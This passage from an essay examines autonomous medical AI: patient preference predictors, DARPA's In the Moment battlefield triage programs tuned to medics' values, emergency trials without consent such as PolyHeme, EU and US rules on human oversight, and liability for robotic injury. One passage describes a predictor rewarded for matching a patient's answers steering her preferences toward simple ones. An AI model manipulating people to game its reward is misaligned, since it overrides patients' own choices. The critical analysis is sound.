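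She would have consented only to a method, though, and the less she knows about what it may lead to, the less her consent covers. A directive that says "follow the program" should not be enough to let a robot amputate her leg. She should be able to name the procedures a machine may carry out based on a prediction, set how confident the program must be, rule out whatever she dreads, and cancel the arrangement at any time while she has capacity.

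Ballantyne and Style, two commentators on the P4, propose a simpler approach in which the program would draft an advance directive while the patient is still well, and she would correct and approve it. Every answer she approves becomes her own decision, so it no longer matters whether the program could have predicted it. This also partly solves the problem of checking predictions, because the patient is the one person who knows the right answers and she can correct the program's mistakes.

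Sharadin's moral objection applies most directly to this arrangement. He regards a P4 as a kind of recommendation system, like those that choose videos. Such systems can improve their accuracy by changing what people want, since some preferences are easier to predict than others. The objection largely fails against the original proposal, because a P4 that reads S's old emails after she has collapsed can no longer change her mind. A program that spends months discussing scenarios with a healthy person, as the one in Singapore is meant to, could easily change her preferences. If its developers reward it when she agrees with its predictions, it may steer her towards simple, typical answers, and a pre-filled form makes it easy for her to accept them. The draft should therefore leave the most serious questions blank, so that she has to answer them before she sees what the program expected.

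## Triage programs modelled on a chosen medic

In the Moment, a research programme run by the US military agency DARPA, tries to copy the priorities of the person giving the treatment, whereas preference predictors copy the patient's. It deals with battlefield triage, which means deciding which casualties get help first. DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the document inviting researchers to apply, calls for programs that can make these decisions "human-off-the-loop", with no person making or supervising them. DARPA ruled out any approach that needed a human to make the difficult decisions.

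The programs choose whom to treat and, to a limited extent, how, but a medic or a separate machine would have to carry out the treatment. DARPA describes two eventual uses. Soldiers with little medical training could follow a program modelled on a group of experienced medics, or a combat hospital could run one tuned to the surgeon in command, who would probably have to answer for its decisions.

### Why copy an expert

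Developers usually test a program by comparing its answers with the right ones. DARPA argues that this is impossible for what it calls difficult decisions, in which trusted experts disagree and no right answer exists. For example, if two casualties need the one free place on a helicopter, one good medic might send the more badly hurt, and another the one more likely to survive.

DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes a method adapted from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where the edge of an organ lies, so researchers check whether a program's line falls within the spread of lines that experts draw. The In the Moment programme checks in the same way whether an algorithm's decisions fall within the spread of experts' decisions. Matt Turek, then the programme's manager, said that developers can build fixed values into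 a self-driving car because the rules of the road stay the same, but that a commander's aims change from one battle to the next.

These programs could also help in practice by letting soldiers draw on the experience of senior medical staff when they might otherwise have to guess. Christopher Rauch, a veteran on one of the research teams, says in Drexel University's *Drexel Joins DARPA Effort to Develop AI Algorithm* that he has seen deployed soldiers dealing with casualties who could not be evacuated immediately.

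The comparison with imaging is only partly convincing. Radiologists outlining an organ are all estimating the same edge, which exists even if nobody can see it exactly. Medics who disagree about the helicopter may agree on every fact and differ in what they value. If a program's choices fall within the experts' range, they are no more unusual than an expert's, but the whole range could still be unacceptable. Disagreement among experts also doesn't prove that there is no right answer. If a capable woman refuses blood, the decision is hers even if doctors disagree about whether to transfuse her.

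### How the method works

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers put a medic through scenarios containing "probes", which are mostly forced choices between a few options.
2. They use his answers to estimate his attributes, such as how strongly he avoids risk. Each attribute is one dimension of a space, so a medic is a point in that space and a group of medics is a cloud of points.
3. They set a program to match the medic, or the densest part of the cloud.
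4. They give the program the same kind of probes and compute an alignment score, usually from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match).
5. They show triage professionals the decisions of the aligned program, an unaligned "baseline" program and a human, without saying which is which, and ask whom they would delegate to.

The last step follows from DARPA's definition of trust, which Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, gives as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to a program. He contrasts ITM's focus on human characteristics with the usual focus on technical measures such as error rates.

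Kitware, a software company, built one set of programs. Its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a method in which a language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute. A formula, rather than the model, then picks the option whose attributes are closest to the medic's. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the paper on this method, gives attributes values between 0 and 1.

An invented example shows how this works. A corporal from the medic's own unit was speeding and crashed into a soldier from another unit, who was not to blame. Both are hurt, and there is one place on the helicopter. The program uses two attributes, how much a medic favours blameless patients (m) and how much he favours his own unit (a). The language model rates evacuating the corporal at m = 0.1 and a = 0.9, and evacuating the other soldier at m = 0.9 and a = 0.1. With ordinary straight-line distance,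 the gap between an option and a medic is

d = √((m_option − m_medic)² + (a_option − a_medic)²)

| Option | Distance from a medic with m = 0.8, a = 0.3 | Distance from a medic with m = 0.3, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate the corporal | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Evacuate the other soldier | 0.22 | 1.00 |

The program evacuates the corporal if it is set to the second medic and the other soldier if it is set to the first, although nothing about either casualty has changed. How badly they are hurt and whether they want to go can affect the result only through the language model's ratings.

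### The triage datasets

An earlier Kitware method simply told a language model which values to have. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tested it on 62 written scenarios. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios so that each answer would show a high or low level of at least one of six attributes:

- Protocol focus: keeping to the rules even when an exception looks sensible.
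- Fairness: treating people alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions.
- Risk aversion: preferring results that vary less.
- Continuing care: staying with current patients instead of switching to new ones.
- Moral desert: favouring patients who behaved well or were not to blame for their injuries.
- Utilitarianism: doing the most good for the group, even if some patients get less care.

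The low-fairness instruction tells the model to favour people of high social status and that its reasoning "should reflect your prejudices". *DecisionFlow* (2025), which tests a later method on the same attributes, calls the twelve high and low settings "target biases".

Hu and colleagues made the answers steadier by running each model five times with the instruction they wanted and five times with its opposite, then subtracting the second set of votes from the first. The best model, Llama 2 13B, went from giving the intended answer about half the time to 83 per cent for high settings and 86 per cent for low ones. Developers have long since replaced all the models in the study. The scores show only that the models could follow instructions about values, so a model set to low fairness gets a high score for making unfair choices. Hu and colleagues left comparison with human decision-makers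 for later work.

One scenario shows how far these attributes are from a patient's own concerns. A medic has six casualties and an inexperienced assistant. If they treat everyone together, each casualty has a moderate chance of survival. If the medic takes three and leaves three to the assistant, three have a high chance and three a low one. Hu and colleagues label the second option risk-averse. Suppose the chances are 50 per cent each in the first case, and 90 or 10 per cent in the second. Three people survive on average either way, but the standard deviation falls from 1.2 survivors to 0.7. The label makes sense for the medic, who gets a more predictable total, but a casualty left to the assistant has his own chance of survival cut from 50 to 10 per cent.

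*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents software for comparing such settings side by side. In its example, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him. With no setting, the model selects the thief for treatment first because his injuries are more serious. When set to high moral desert, the same model selects the other person first, on the ground that this person has more "moral merit".

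A medic who did this to wounded soldiers would break the law. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment, though it leaves room for other considerations when two casualties are equally urgent. Hu and colleagues describe such a case, in which an ambulance worker has already loaded an armed robber into the ambulance and then learns that the shop clerk the robber shot is in equally serious condition. When set to high continuing care, the model takes the robber. But in the *ALIGN* example the injuries are unequal, and the setting overrides that difference.

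Across all six attributes, the four general-purpose models that Ravichandran and colleagues instructed in this way gave the intended answer 66 to 75 per cent of the time. A model that ignored the setting would score about 50 per cent, because high and low settings call for opposite answers. A model with 70 billion parameters did no better than one with 7 billion. Two versions of Kaleido, a model built to judge how values bear on an action, scored 81 and 83 per cent overall but 50 per cent on fairness. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not link alignment to any clinical outcome. If they had, a high setting for moral desert might have counted as harmful, since the thief could die while he waits.

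### What the medics preferred

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report how medics responded to such programs. They are mainly from the programme's evaluation and research teams, and their presentation uses four attributes:

| Attribute | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far someone prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for the situation |
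| Affiliation focus | How far someone prioritises patients by how closely they are linked to his or her own military unit |
| Personal safety | How far someone puts his or her own safety first when triage is dangerous |
| Search or stay | How far someone prioritises looking for more casualties over treating the current ones |

Concern for personal safety is an odd trait for a robot to copy from a medic. A medic under fire may stay behind a wall to protect his life. A robot that copied his caution could leave a casualty in the open for no good reason, since it has no life to protect. The trait makes more sense in a program that tells a human medic where to go.

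McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, including 52 combat medics, and reported results for 64. They measured each participant's attributes and picked the settings that matched that person best and worst. Each participant then saw decisions by an aligned, a baseline and a misaligned program, and rated how much they trusted each one.

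Participants trusted a program more if it decided as they did, but the link was weak. On a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation (r) was .22 when the program matched one attribute and .23 when it matched several. Alignment therefore accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust (the square of r). If both measures follow a bell curve, a program with above-average alignment would get an above-average trust rating about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. The link is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .002 and p < .001), but it is too weak for a commander to use an alignment score to predict how far a particular medic would trust a program.

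DARPA's preliminary targets for the link between alignment and trust were 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second. It planned to measure the link with a different statistic, the intraclass correlation, but this is usually no higher than r on the same data, so the result appears to miss even the first target.

The delegation result looks much better. When participants had to choose between the aligned program and the baseline, they picked the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. DARPA's target was 60 per cent for the first phase and 85 per cent for the second, though one passage gives 80. Even if each participant's choices count as a single opinion, the margin of error is only about nine points either way.

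A weak correlation and a strong preference can both be real because trust ratings depend partly on how trusting a person is in general, and a direct comparison removes that influence. For example, someone who rates every machine two out of five for trust can still consistently prefer one to another.

But participants had to choose one of the two programs, so the 85 per cent cannot show that anyone wants to delegate. It includes any medic who would never let either program triage a casualty. McVay and colleagues do not report how often participants would have rejected both programs or preferred a human, although DARPA's original plan included a human for comparison. The baseline was also easy to beat, since it had no information about the medic's priorities.

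McVay and colleagues tried to check whether the attributes predict how people behave, not only how they answer a test. They report that participants' scores predicted what they did in a virtual-reality emergency, including the order in which they treated casualties and whom they evacuated. They do not give effect sizes, so it is hard to know how well the scores would predict what a medic does in the field.

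### Objections to delegating triage

A person can trust a program that is wrong. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared physicians' reliance on two AI systems with the systems' accuracy, and put over-reliance, meaning trust in an AI's wrong answers, at 24 per cent for one system and 27 per cent for the other. The questions in that study had right answers to check against, but In the Moment deals with decisions that supposedly have none, so misplaced trust would be harder to notice.

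A triage program that copies a medic also copies the medic's prejudices. In *War and Technology*, the military ethicist Shannon French argues that the kinds of errors a triage system makes matter as well as their number. A system that made fewer errors than medics overall, but consistently underestimated the chances of one sex or race, would be unethical to use. If the medic has the same bias, an alignment score would not expose it, because the program and the medic would agree.

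French also doubts that AI would spare medics moral injury, the damage people suffer when they lose confidence that they or others will act justly. Drawing on work by Sara Gaines, French argues that a medic who disagrees with the machine may still feel guilty about the casualty it passed over. In the Moment would partly address this, since an aligned program should make decisions that its medic agrees with, but it wouldn't help a soldier who has to follow a program modelled on somebody else.

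French concludes that a human should stay in the loop in decisions about who lives and who dies. This is hard to dispute in a hospital full of surgeons, but less helpful to an isolated squad where the only person available to decide is a private with a first-aid course. French cites a study in which less experienced doctors tended to defer to an AI system while senior ones trusted their own judgement, so the private would probably approve whatever the program chose. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the company's system as supporting human judgement rather than overriding it, but DARPA's stated aim is to remove the human from the decision.

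*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that delegating every decision to a program is rational only under extreme conditions. Even if the program shares the delegator's values, the delegator must defer completely to its expectations about what will happen. If their values differ, those values must still be almost perfectly aligned. A match on four attributes falls far short of that, so a commander would do better to delegate a narrow, well-tested kind of decision, such as the order in which stable casualties fly out.

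### The casualty's own wishes

Neither the four attributes nor the six in the earlier dataset include the patient's wishes. McVay and colleagues also measured the medic's trust, whereas a question about consent concerns the patient's. DARPA quotes a definition of trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, but when a medic delegates a decision, it is the casualty's body that is at risk. *Not someone, but something* (2025) describes trust in healthcare as something patients give when they put themselves in the hands of a clinician, who takes on responsibility in return, and a medic's preference for one program over another cannot replace that trust.

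Dr. David Shulman gave Georgette Malette a blood transfusion despite her card refusing one. A program perfectly aligned with him would have done the same. He would have had every reason to delegate the decision to it, yet the transfusion would have wronged her just as his did.

Supporters could reply that casualties have never chosen their medic's values. An unconscious soldier is treated by whoever reaches him first, whether or not that medic is partial. An army can at least inspect a program's settings, and a commander can turn affiliation focus down to zero, which is hard to do with a person. This is a real advantage, but a program's partiality could also affect far more people. A partial medic affects only the casualties he meets, while DARPA imagines one group's standard spreading across the entire force.

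Triage also settles a different question from consent, since it determines who is treated first rather than who may be treated. Patients have no right to be treated first, even if they consent, so a program can legitimately use attributes like search or stay to rank people who would all accept help. But it has to account for refusals before it ranks them. Suppose three soldiers are bleeding internally, there is one surgical robot, and the soldier whom the program ranks first has refused surgery. If the robot acts on the ranking, it wrongs him, and one of the others may die as a result. A safer system would remove him from the list for surgery, keep him on the list for any care he accepts, and check the conditions of the emergency exception separately for each of the others.

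*Position* (2026), which argues that AI should mirror human reasoning, includes survey questions about whether people would trust an AI more if they could correct its decision strategy. When an army asks its soldiers before deployment which treatments they refuse, it could give them some of that control by also asking which triage rules they would accept. It could not ask civilians or enemy prisoners in advance, which is another reason to keep affiliation focus at zero.

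The programme's main work has moved away from patients for now. DARPA had planned to spend the second phase on mass-casualty events, but according to Kitware, the phase that began in April 2025 extends the work to cyber security, where programs weigh the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. McVay and colleagues list a "patient advocate" program among possible medical uses, which would bring a patient's lifestyle and treatment priorities into medical decisions. Such a program would at least measure the patient rather than a medic, though its prediction would still not be consent.

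## Testing, authorising and answering for such machines

To show that a machine helps unconscious patients who cannot consent, researchers eventually have to test it on such patients. They can first test the roadside machine on animals, and then on patients who agree to it before a planned operation. But those patients are stable, and a machine that does well on them may still fail on someone who is bleeding to death.

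The emergency exception to informed consent doesn't cover randomised trials of these machines. It lets doctors give treatment they believe the patient needs, whereas a randomised trial assigns the machine by chance, and much of the benefit goes to later patients.

### The American rule for research without consent

The FDA allowed such trials in 1996 under what *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) calls a "narrow exception". The current text is 21 CFR 50.24, eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee that vets research on people, may approve a trial without requiring consent from every participant if it documents that the trial meets a list of conditions. A licensed physician who is not otherwise involved in the trial must also agree.

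Suppose a company wants to test the roadside machine at twenty remote posts. When an unconscious patient arrives with signs of abdominal bleeding, a computer randomly assigns him either to surgery by the machine or to all the non-surgical care the post can provide until a surgeon arrives.

Patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial must be necessary to find out whether the new treatment is safe and effective. Surgery for abdominal bleeding works, but no surgeon can reach the cyclist in time, so the remote posts qualify for the trial, while a city hospital with a trauma team would not.

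Consent must also be infeasible for all three of these reasons: the patients' condition prevents them from consenting, the treatment can't wait for a legal representative, and there is no reasonable way to identify likely participants in advance. Researchers can't identify in advance the cyclists who will crash on a public road next year, for example. A trial of DARPA's bleeding-control robot on American troops would probably fail this third condition, because an army can list the soldiers it is about to deploy. A separate statute, 10 USC 980, bars the US military from paying for research without advance consent unless the Secretary of Defense waives the requirement.

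The trial must offer participants a prospect of direct benefit, supported by animal and other preclinical studies, with risks that are reasonable given their condition and the alternatives. The roadside machine doesn't yet meet this requirement because the animal evidence doesn't exist. The company must also show that it couldn't practicably run the trial without the waiver, which is a reason to learn as much as possible from consenting patients first.

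The investigators must work out how long treatment can wait and commit to trying to reach each patient's legal representative within that time. If they can't reach one, they must try, if feasible, to reach another family member and ask whether he or she objects. For the cyclist, somebody has to spend the hour trying to find out who he is. A post that has lost its connection can't do this, and the investigators wouldn't know that the machine had enrolled him. The rule therefore seems to exclude a trial in the situation for which people want the machine, where it is cut off from everyone.

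The company could get round this by keeping the connection open during the trial, so that a surgeon can watch and take over if something goes wrong. It would then count how often she took over. If she did so in 3 of 60 operations, about one in twenty might have gone wrong at a post with no connection.

The IRB must approve a consent form for patients or representatives whom the investigators can ask, and procedures for families who want to object. An independent committee must monitor the data. The investigators must tell the patient as soon as feasible that he was in a trial and that he may leave it without penalty. If his operation is over, leaving does little more than let him refuse the follow-up. If he dies before they tell him, they must tell his representative or family if they can. The company also needs a separate FDA application for the trial. If an IRB turns the trial down, the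 company must give the reasons to the FDA and to any other IRB reviewing the same or a similar trial, so it can't hide the refusal while looking for a more lenient IRB.

Before the trial starts, the investigators must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come, and publicly disclose its plans, risks and expected benefits. They must publish the results when it ends. Consultation can show the IRB what local people fear and give those who dislike the idea a chance to say so, but it doesn't give the community a veto or count as anyone's consent. The community around a remote road is hard to define, because many people who crash there live elsewhere. The company could consult nearby villages and cycling clubs and put up signs along the route, but it would still miss a visitor who rented a bicycle on the morning of the crash.

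The rule provides for objections from the family but does not require investigators to look for the patient's own earlier refusal, which is an important omission. Article 68 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation is better on this point because it requires investigators to certify that they know of no earlier objection by the patient. It also allows such research only if the risk is minimal compared with standard treatment, a condition that a first trial of a surgical machine might never meet.

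The US Department of Health and Human Services has a parallel waiver for research that the FDA does not regulate. According to UCSF IRB's *Research in Emergency Settings*, it is essentially identical to the FDA's, except that it doesn't cover prisoners, pregnant women, fetuses or in vitro fertilisation. Excluding pregnant women would matter a good deal for a machine like this one, because a ruptured ectopic pregnancy is a common cause of sudden bleeding into the abdomen.

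The number of people the trial would need depends on how well the machine works. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 per cent of patients survive without the machine. If it raises survival to 55 per cent, the gain assumed earlier, a trial with about 27 patients in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If it raises survival only to 30 per cent, each group would need about 290 patients for the same chance. If 3 per cent of patients would have refused, the small trial would operate on about one unwilling person and the large one on about nine. But the small trial would provide weaker evidence of safety, because 27 operations without a particular injury would still be compatible with an injury rate of about 11 per cent.

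### The PolyHeme trial

The best-known dispute about the rule concerns PolyHeme, a blood substitute that Northfield Laboratories made from human haemoglobin. Ambulances rarely carried blood, so crews gave badly bleeding patients salt solution, which does not carry oxygen as blood does. In Northfield's trial, crews gave patients either salt solution or PolyHeme without asking them. At the hospital, patients in the salt solution group could receive donated blood, while those in the PolyHeme group kept getting PolyHeme instead, up to six units in the first 12 hours.

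Kenneth Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson objected to the hospital phase in an open letter to IRBs in 2006. They accepted that the available treatment was unsatisfactory in the ambulance, but argued that the hospital had blood, so the trial no longer met the rule's first condition there and patients should have been given blood. Northfield's defenders could reply that transfused blood also has risks, and that using PolyHeme for longer showed how it would perform on a battlefield or during a long rural transfer. Those points might have justified asking patients to take part, but they are poor reasons for withholding a proven treatment from people who never agreed.

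Disclosure was the other problem. In 2006 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that in an earlier trial on patients having planned surgery, 10 of the 81 given PolyHeme had heart attacks, compared with none of the 71 in the comparison group. Northfield disputed that PolyHeme was to blame, but it had not published these results, so communities could hardly judge the risks of the ambulance trial. People who wanted to opt out could ask for a bracelet to wear, but only if they had heard of the trial.

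Ernest Moore and colleagues published the results in 2009. The trial included 714 patients at 29 trauma centres. Within 30 days, 13.4 per cent of the PolyHeme group and 9.6 per cent of the comparison group had died. The difference could be due to chance, since the figures are compatible with a range from about one fewer death to eight more per hundred patients given PolyHeme. Investigators reported heart attacks in 3 per cent of the PolyHeme group and 1 per cent of the comparison group. The FDA declined to approve PolyHeme, and Northfield closed in 2009.

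The failure doesn't show that starting the trial was wrong, because finding out that a plausible treatment may be harmful is one purpose of a trial. But the objection about the hospital phase also applies to the roadside machine. If a surgeon arrives by helicopter while a patient is waiting for the machine, the trial's rules must allow her to operate, even if that complicates the statistical analysis.

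### What current law requires of human control

After a successful trial, a machine still needs regulators' approval before it can be sold. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains the most explicit demand for human control. It requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard its output, and stop it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* adds that if the technology causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the maker's instructions about when to intervene.

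Article 14 does not bind surgical robots yet. An AI medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, and a surgical robot would certainly need that assessment. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules for such products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company that installed its machines in 2027 and left the design alone could therefore avoid Article 14 indefinitely, but a public health service with the same machines would have to comply by the 2030 deadline.

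The article may also change before it applies. The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit several of the Act's requirements, including human oversight, where product law already gives equal or better protection. Taylor Wessing describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would make the medical device rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. The European Parliament's health committee supports removing duplicate requirements but wants medical institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*.

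If Article 14 applied as it stands, a machine designed to operate with nobody able to watch or stop it would be very hard to sell in the EU. The maker could argue that oversight only has to suit the machine's autonomy and the context of its use, and that strict built-in limits are the best oversight a remote post can have. That argument is more convincing for a machine that a surgeon normally supervises but that loses its connection halfway through an operation. Stopping with the abdomen open would not protect the patient, so the maker could reasonably design the machine to clamp the vessel, make the patient safe and wait.

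The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Surgery plainly has such effects. The article makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person explicitly consents to. A decision that uses health data also requires either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

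An unconscious cyclist can't give explicit consent. Elsewhere the GDPR permits the use of health data to protect the life of someone who cannot consent, but Article 22 does not accept that as a ground for automated decisions. Read literally, then, the law lets the machine examine him but not decide by itself to operate, unless a legislature has passed a law for the purpose. (Britain rewrote its own version in 2025 but kept a similar restriction for health data.) This reading seems too broad, since it would also seem to cover the fully automatic defibrillators that hang in stations without objections under privacy law. A judge might well look for a way around it. Still, a health service would be unwise to rely on that when it could ask for legislation, which would also make elected politicians decide whether they want such machines.

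American law has no general equivalent of either article. The FDA assesses whether a device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use, and reserves its strictest review, premarket approval, for the riskiest devices. It has authorised machines that reach a conclusion without a clinician, including, in 2018, a program now called LumineticsCore that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs. A wrong result from that program usually delays treatment rather than causing immediate injury, so its authorisation is a modest precedent for surgery. The surgical robots the agency has cleared reach level 3 at most.

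So the FDA could in principle approve a machine that operates when no human can be reached, if the trials were good enough. A more practical obstacle is the rule for prescription devices, which are safe only under a licensed practitioner's supervision. A doctor could order the machine for a post, much as doctors have overseen public defibrillator schemes, but she would hardly be supervising an operation she doesn't know is happening. The FDA would have to decide that the machine is safe without a practitioner, as it has for some home defibrillators.

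### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of what learning machines do. We hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew enough about what would happen and had enough control over it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory follows rules that its makers did not write and its operators cannot read. Neither group can predict how it will behave in a new situation, so neither is responsible, and the machine itself cannot be responsible either.

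Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) by considering who could be held responsible for the deaths they cause. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong target. The commanding officer gave an order that did not determine the choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks that somebody must be answerable for deaths in war, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

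O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues, in *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence*, are not convinced that surgical robots create a responsibility gap. They divide responsibility into accountability (being able to explain what happened), liability (having to pay for it) and culpability (deserving punishment). They argue that a robot that gives a hundred times the right dose of a drug has behaved abnormally but not unpredictably, because giving drugs was its job. Unpredictable behaviour would be something unrelated to that job, such as announcing that it would rather be a poet. If a robot is so unpredictable that it injures people, it is defective, and courts can hold its maker liable.

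This works well for liability but less well for blame. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go, made moves that surprised experts, although everyone knew it was designed to win. In surgery, though, a particular move can injure the patient even when everyone knows that the robot is designed to stop the bleeding. The better reply to Matthias is that blame doesn't require people to foresee the exact injury. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is to blame if a child is shot, even without knowing which child would pick it up. If the makers knew that their machine would sometimes clip the wrong vessel and could have reduced the risk at reasonable cost, they are to blame for not doing so.

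The machine could injure the cyclist even if its makers had tested it thoroughly and the health service had maintained it. Careful human surgeons also injure patients, and people call it a complication and don't look for a culprit. But after an injury by a machine, the cyclist has no surgeon who can tell him why she did what she did. O'Sullivan and colleagues propose a recorder like an aircraft's, which would store the robot's inputs, internal states and outputs. They admit that even a complete record of a complex program may not explain its choice.

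Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that the gap could be filled by a person of suitable standing who volunteers in advance to accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A medical director could do the same for the roadside posts. She would have to meet the injured cyclist, explain what is known, and decide whether to switch the other machines off, though agreeing to take the blame wouldn't make her guilty of anything. She would also have a strong motive to check the machine before agreeing.

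It is much less fair to blame a supervising doctor who could have done nothing. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Uber's self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Vuletić and Koprivčić (2023), in *Who is Liable for the Mistake in Treatment*, use the case to illustrate the problem of blame and describe the driver as a passenger, though she was there to watch the road. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. They accused the driver of watching a television show on her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been careless, but people are known to be bad at staying alert for hours beside a machine they rarely have to correct. A remote surgeon watching six robots at once would be in a similar position. The surgeon should answer for a mistake only if she had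 the information, time and controls to prevent it.

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested making advanced robots "electronic persons" that could themselves be liable. O'Sullivan and colleagues object that a company, unlike a robot, always has people behind it, and that the scheme could let manufacturers escape liability. A robot owns nothing, so someone else would have to fund any compensation it owed, and the law may as well hold them liable directly.

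### When the operation goes wrong

Suppose the machine operates on the unconscious cyclist, misidentifies the main artery of his small bowel as the torn vessel, and clips it. He lives, but surgeons later have to remove most of his bowel, and he will need to be fed through a vein for the rest of his life. He could bring three kinds of claim.

Battery is intentional contact with a person's body without consent or another lawful justification. A patient who sues for battery need not prove that anyone was careless, or even that the operation caused harm. Georgette Malette won her case although her doctor may well have saved her life. A machine can't commit battery because it isn't a legal person, but its owners may be liable even if they were absent. In *Katko v Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun to fire at anyone who opened a bedroom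 door in their empty farmhouse. They were not there when it shot a trespasser in the leg. A health service that sets up a machine to operate on anyone who meets its criteria also intends the contact, although it does so to treat patients, and would have to rely on necessity or the emergency exception. The law has not settled whether either covers a machine, so a patient's claim might succeed even if the operation had gone perfectly.

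To prove negligence, an injured patient has to show that someone owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused his injury. The machine cannot be negligent, so he needs a human failing, such as a missed software update or inadequate testing. A robot programmed with every surgical guideline can still misidentify an artery and clip the wrong one. Vuletić and Koprivčić are therefore too optimistic when they argue that breach of professional standards will stop being a useful test for fully autonomous robots, because makers will program them with those standards and the chance of a breach will be close to zero. A court could ask whether a surgeon who made the same mistake in the same conditions would have been negligent and, if so, hold the health service liable as if it had employed her. English hospitals already owe their patients some duties that they can't escape by delegating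 the work.

Causation is harder to prove if the patient dies. In English law, his family must show that careful treatment would more likely than not have saved him. If the machine raises survival from 20 to 55 per cent, as in the earlier example, a careful operation would probably have saved him, so the family can win. If it raises survival from 10 to 45 per cent, the benefit is just as large, but he would probably have died anyway, so the family gets nothing for the death. The law therefore gives the weakest incentive for care to those who treat the patients least likely to survive, and these are the patients the roadside machine is meant for.

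In Europe, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if nobody was careless. The claimant must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect injured him. A new EU directive, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is at least likely. One bad result does not prove a defect, because a machine that clips the wrong artery less often than surgeons do may be as safe as people are entitled to expect. In the United States, the claim could fail because federal law blocks many state claims over devices that have gone through premarket approval, as the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008). Premarket approval is the strictest form of review and applies to the riskiest devices,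 so patients injured by those devices may have the least chance of compensation.

The three claims do best on different facts:

| What else happened | Battery | Negligence | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone was careful, and the cyclist had refused nothing | Fails if necessity or the emergency exception covers the machine | Doubtful, unless the court compares the machine with a careful surgeon | Possible, if the design was less safe than people could expect |
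| The health service had ignored reports of two similar mistakes | Unchanged | Strong against the health service | Stronger, if the maker also knew and gave no warning |
| He carried a card refusing surgery, which the camera recorded but no program read | Strong, if the court treats the recording as knowledge | Strong against whoever built or installed a machine that ignores refusals | Possible, since the failure to read the card may itself be a defect |

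Criminal charges are less likely. Vuletić and Koprivčić note that American prosecutors mostly leave medical errors to civil claims and prosecute only extreme cases, such as an anaesthetist accused of dozing off while a child died. Several European countries prosecute more readily. In Germany, surgery counts as bodily harm unless something such as the patient's consent justifies it, so prosecutors could base a case on the missing consent without proving a breach of professional standards. They would still have to prove that a particular person caused the harm and could have foreseen it. In a Croatian case that Vuletić and Koprivčić describe, experts found that doctors had failed to order the right tests for a very sick man, but prosecutors dropped the complaint because nobody could be certain that the tests would have saved him. A defence lawyer would point out that the cyclist was already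 about to die when the machine reached him.

A carefully made machine may still injure a patient through nobody's fault. A patient who consented gets no compensation if a known risk harms her, partly because she accepted that risk. The cyclist accepted none, so he has a stronger claim to no-fault compensation, such as New Zealand gives to everyone injured by medical treatment. His claim is stronger still if he was in a trial, because he bore part of the risk for the sake of later patients. American rules don't oblige sponsors to compensate people hurt in research. However, the protections that eCFR lists for trials without consent are a minimum, so an IRB could refuse to approve the trial of the roadside machine until the company had set aside money for the people it injures.
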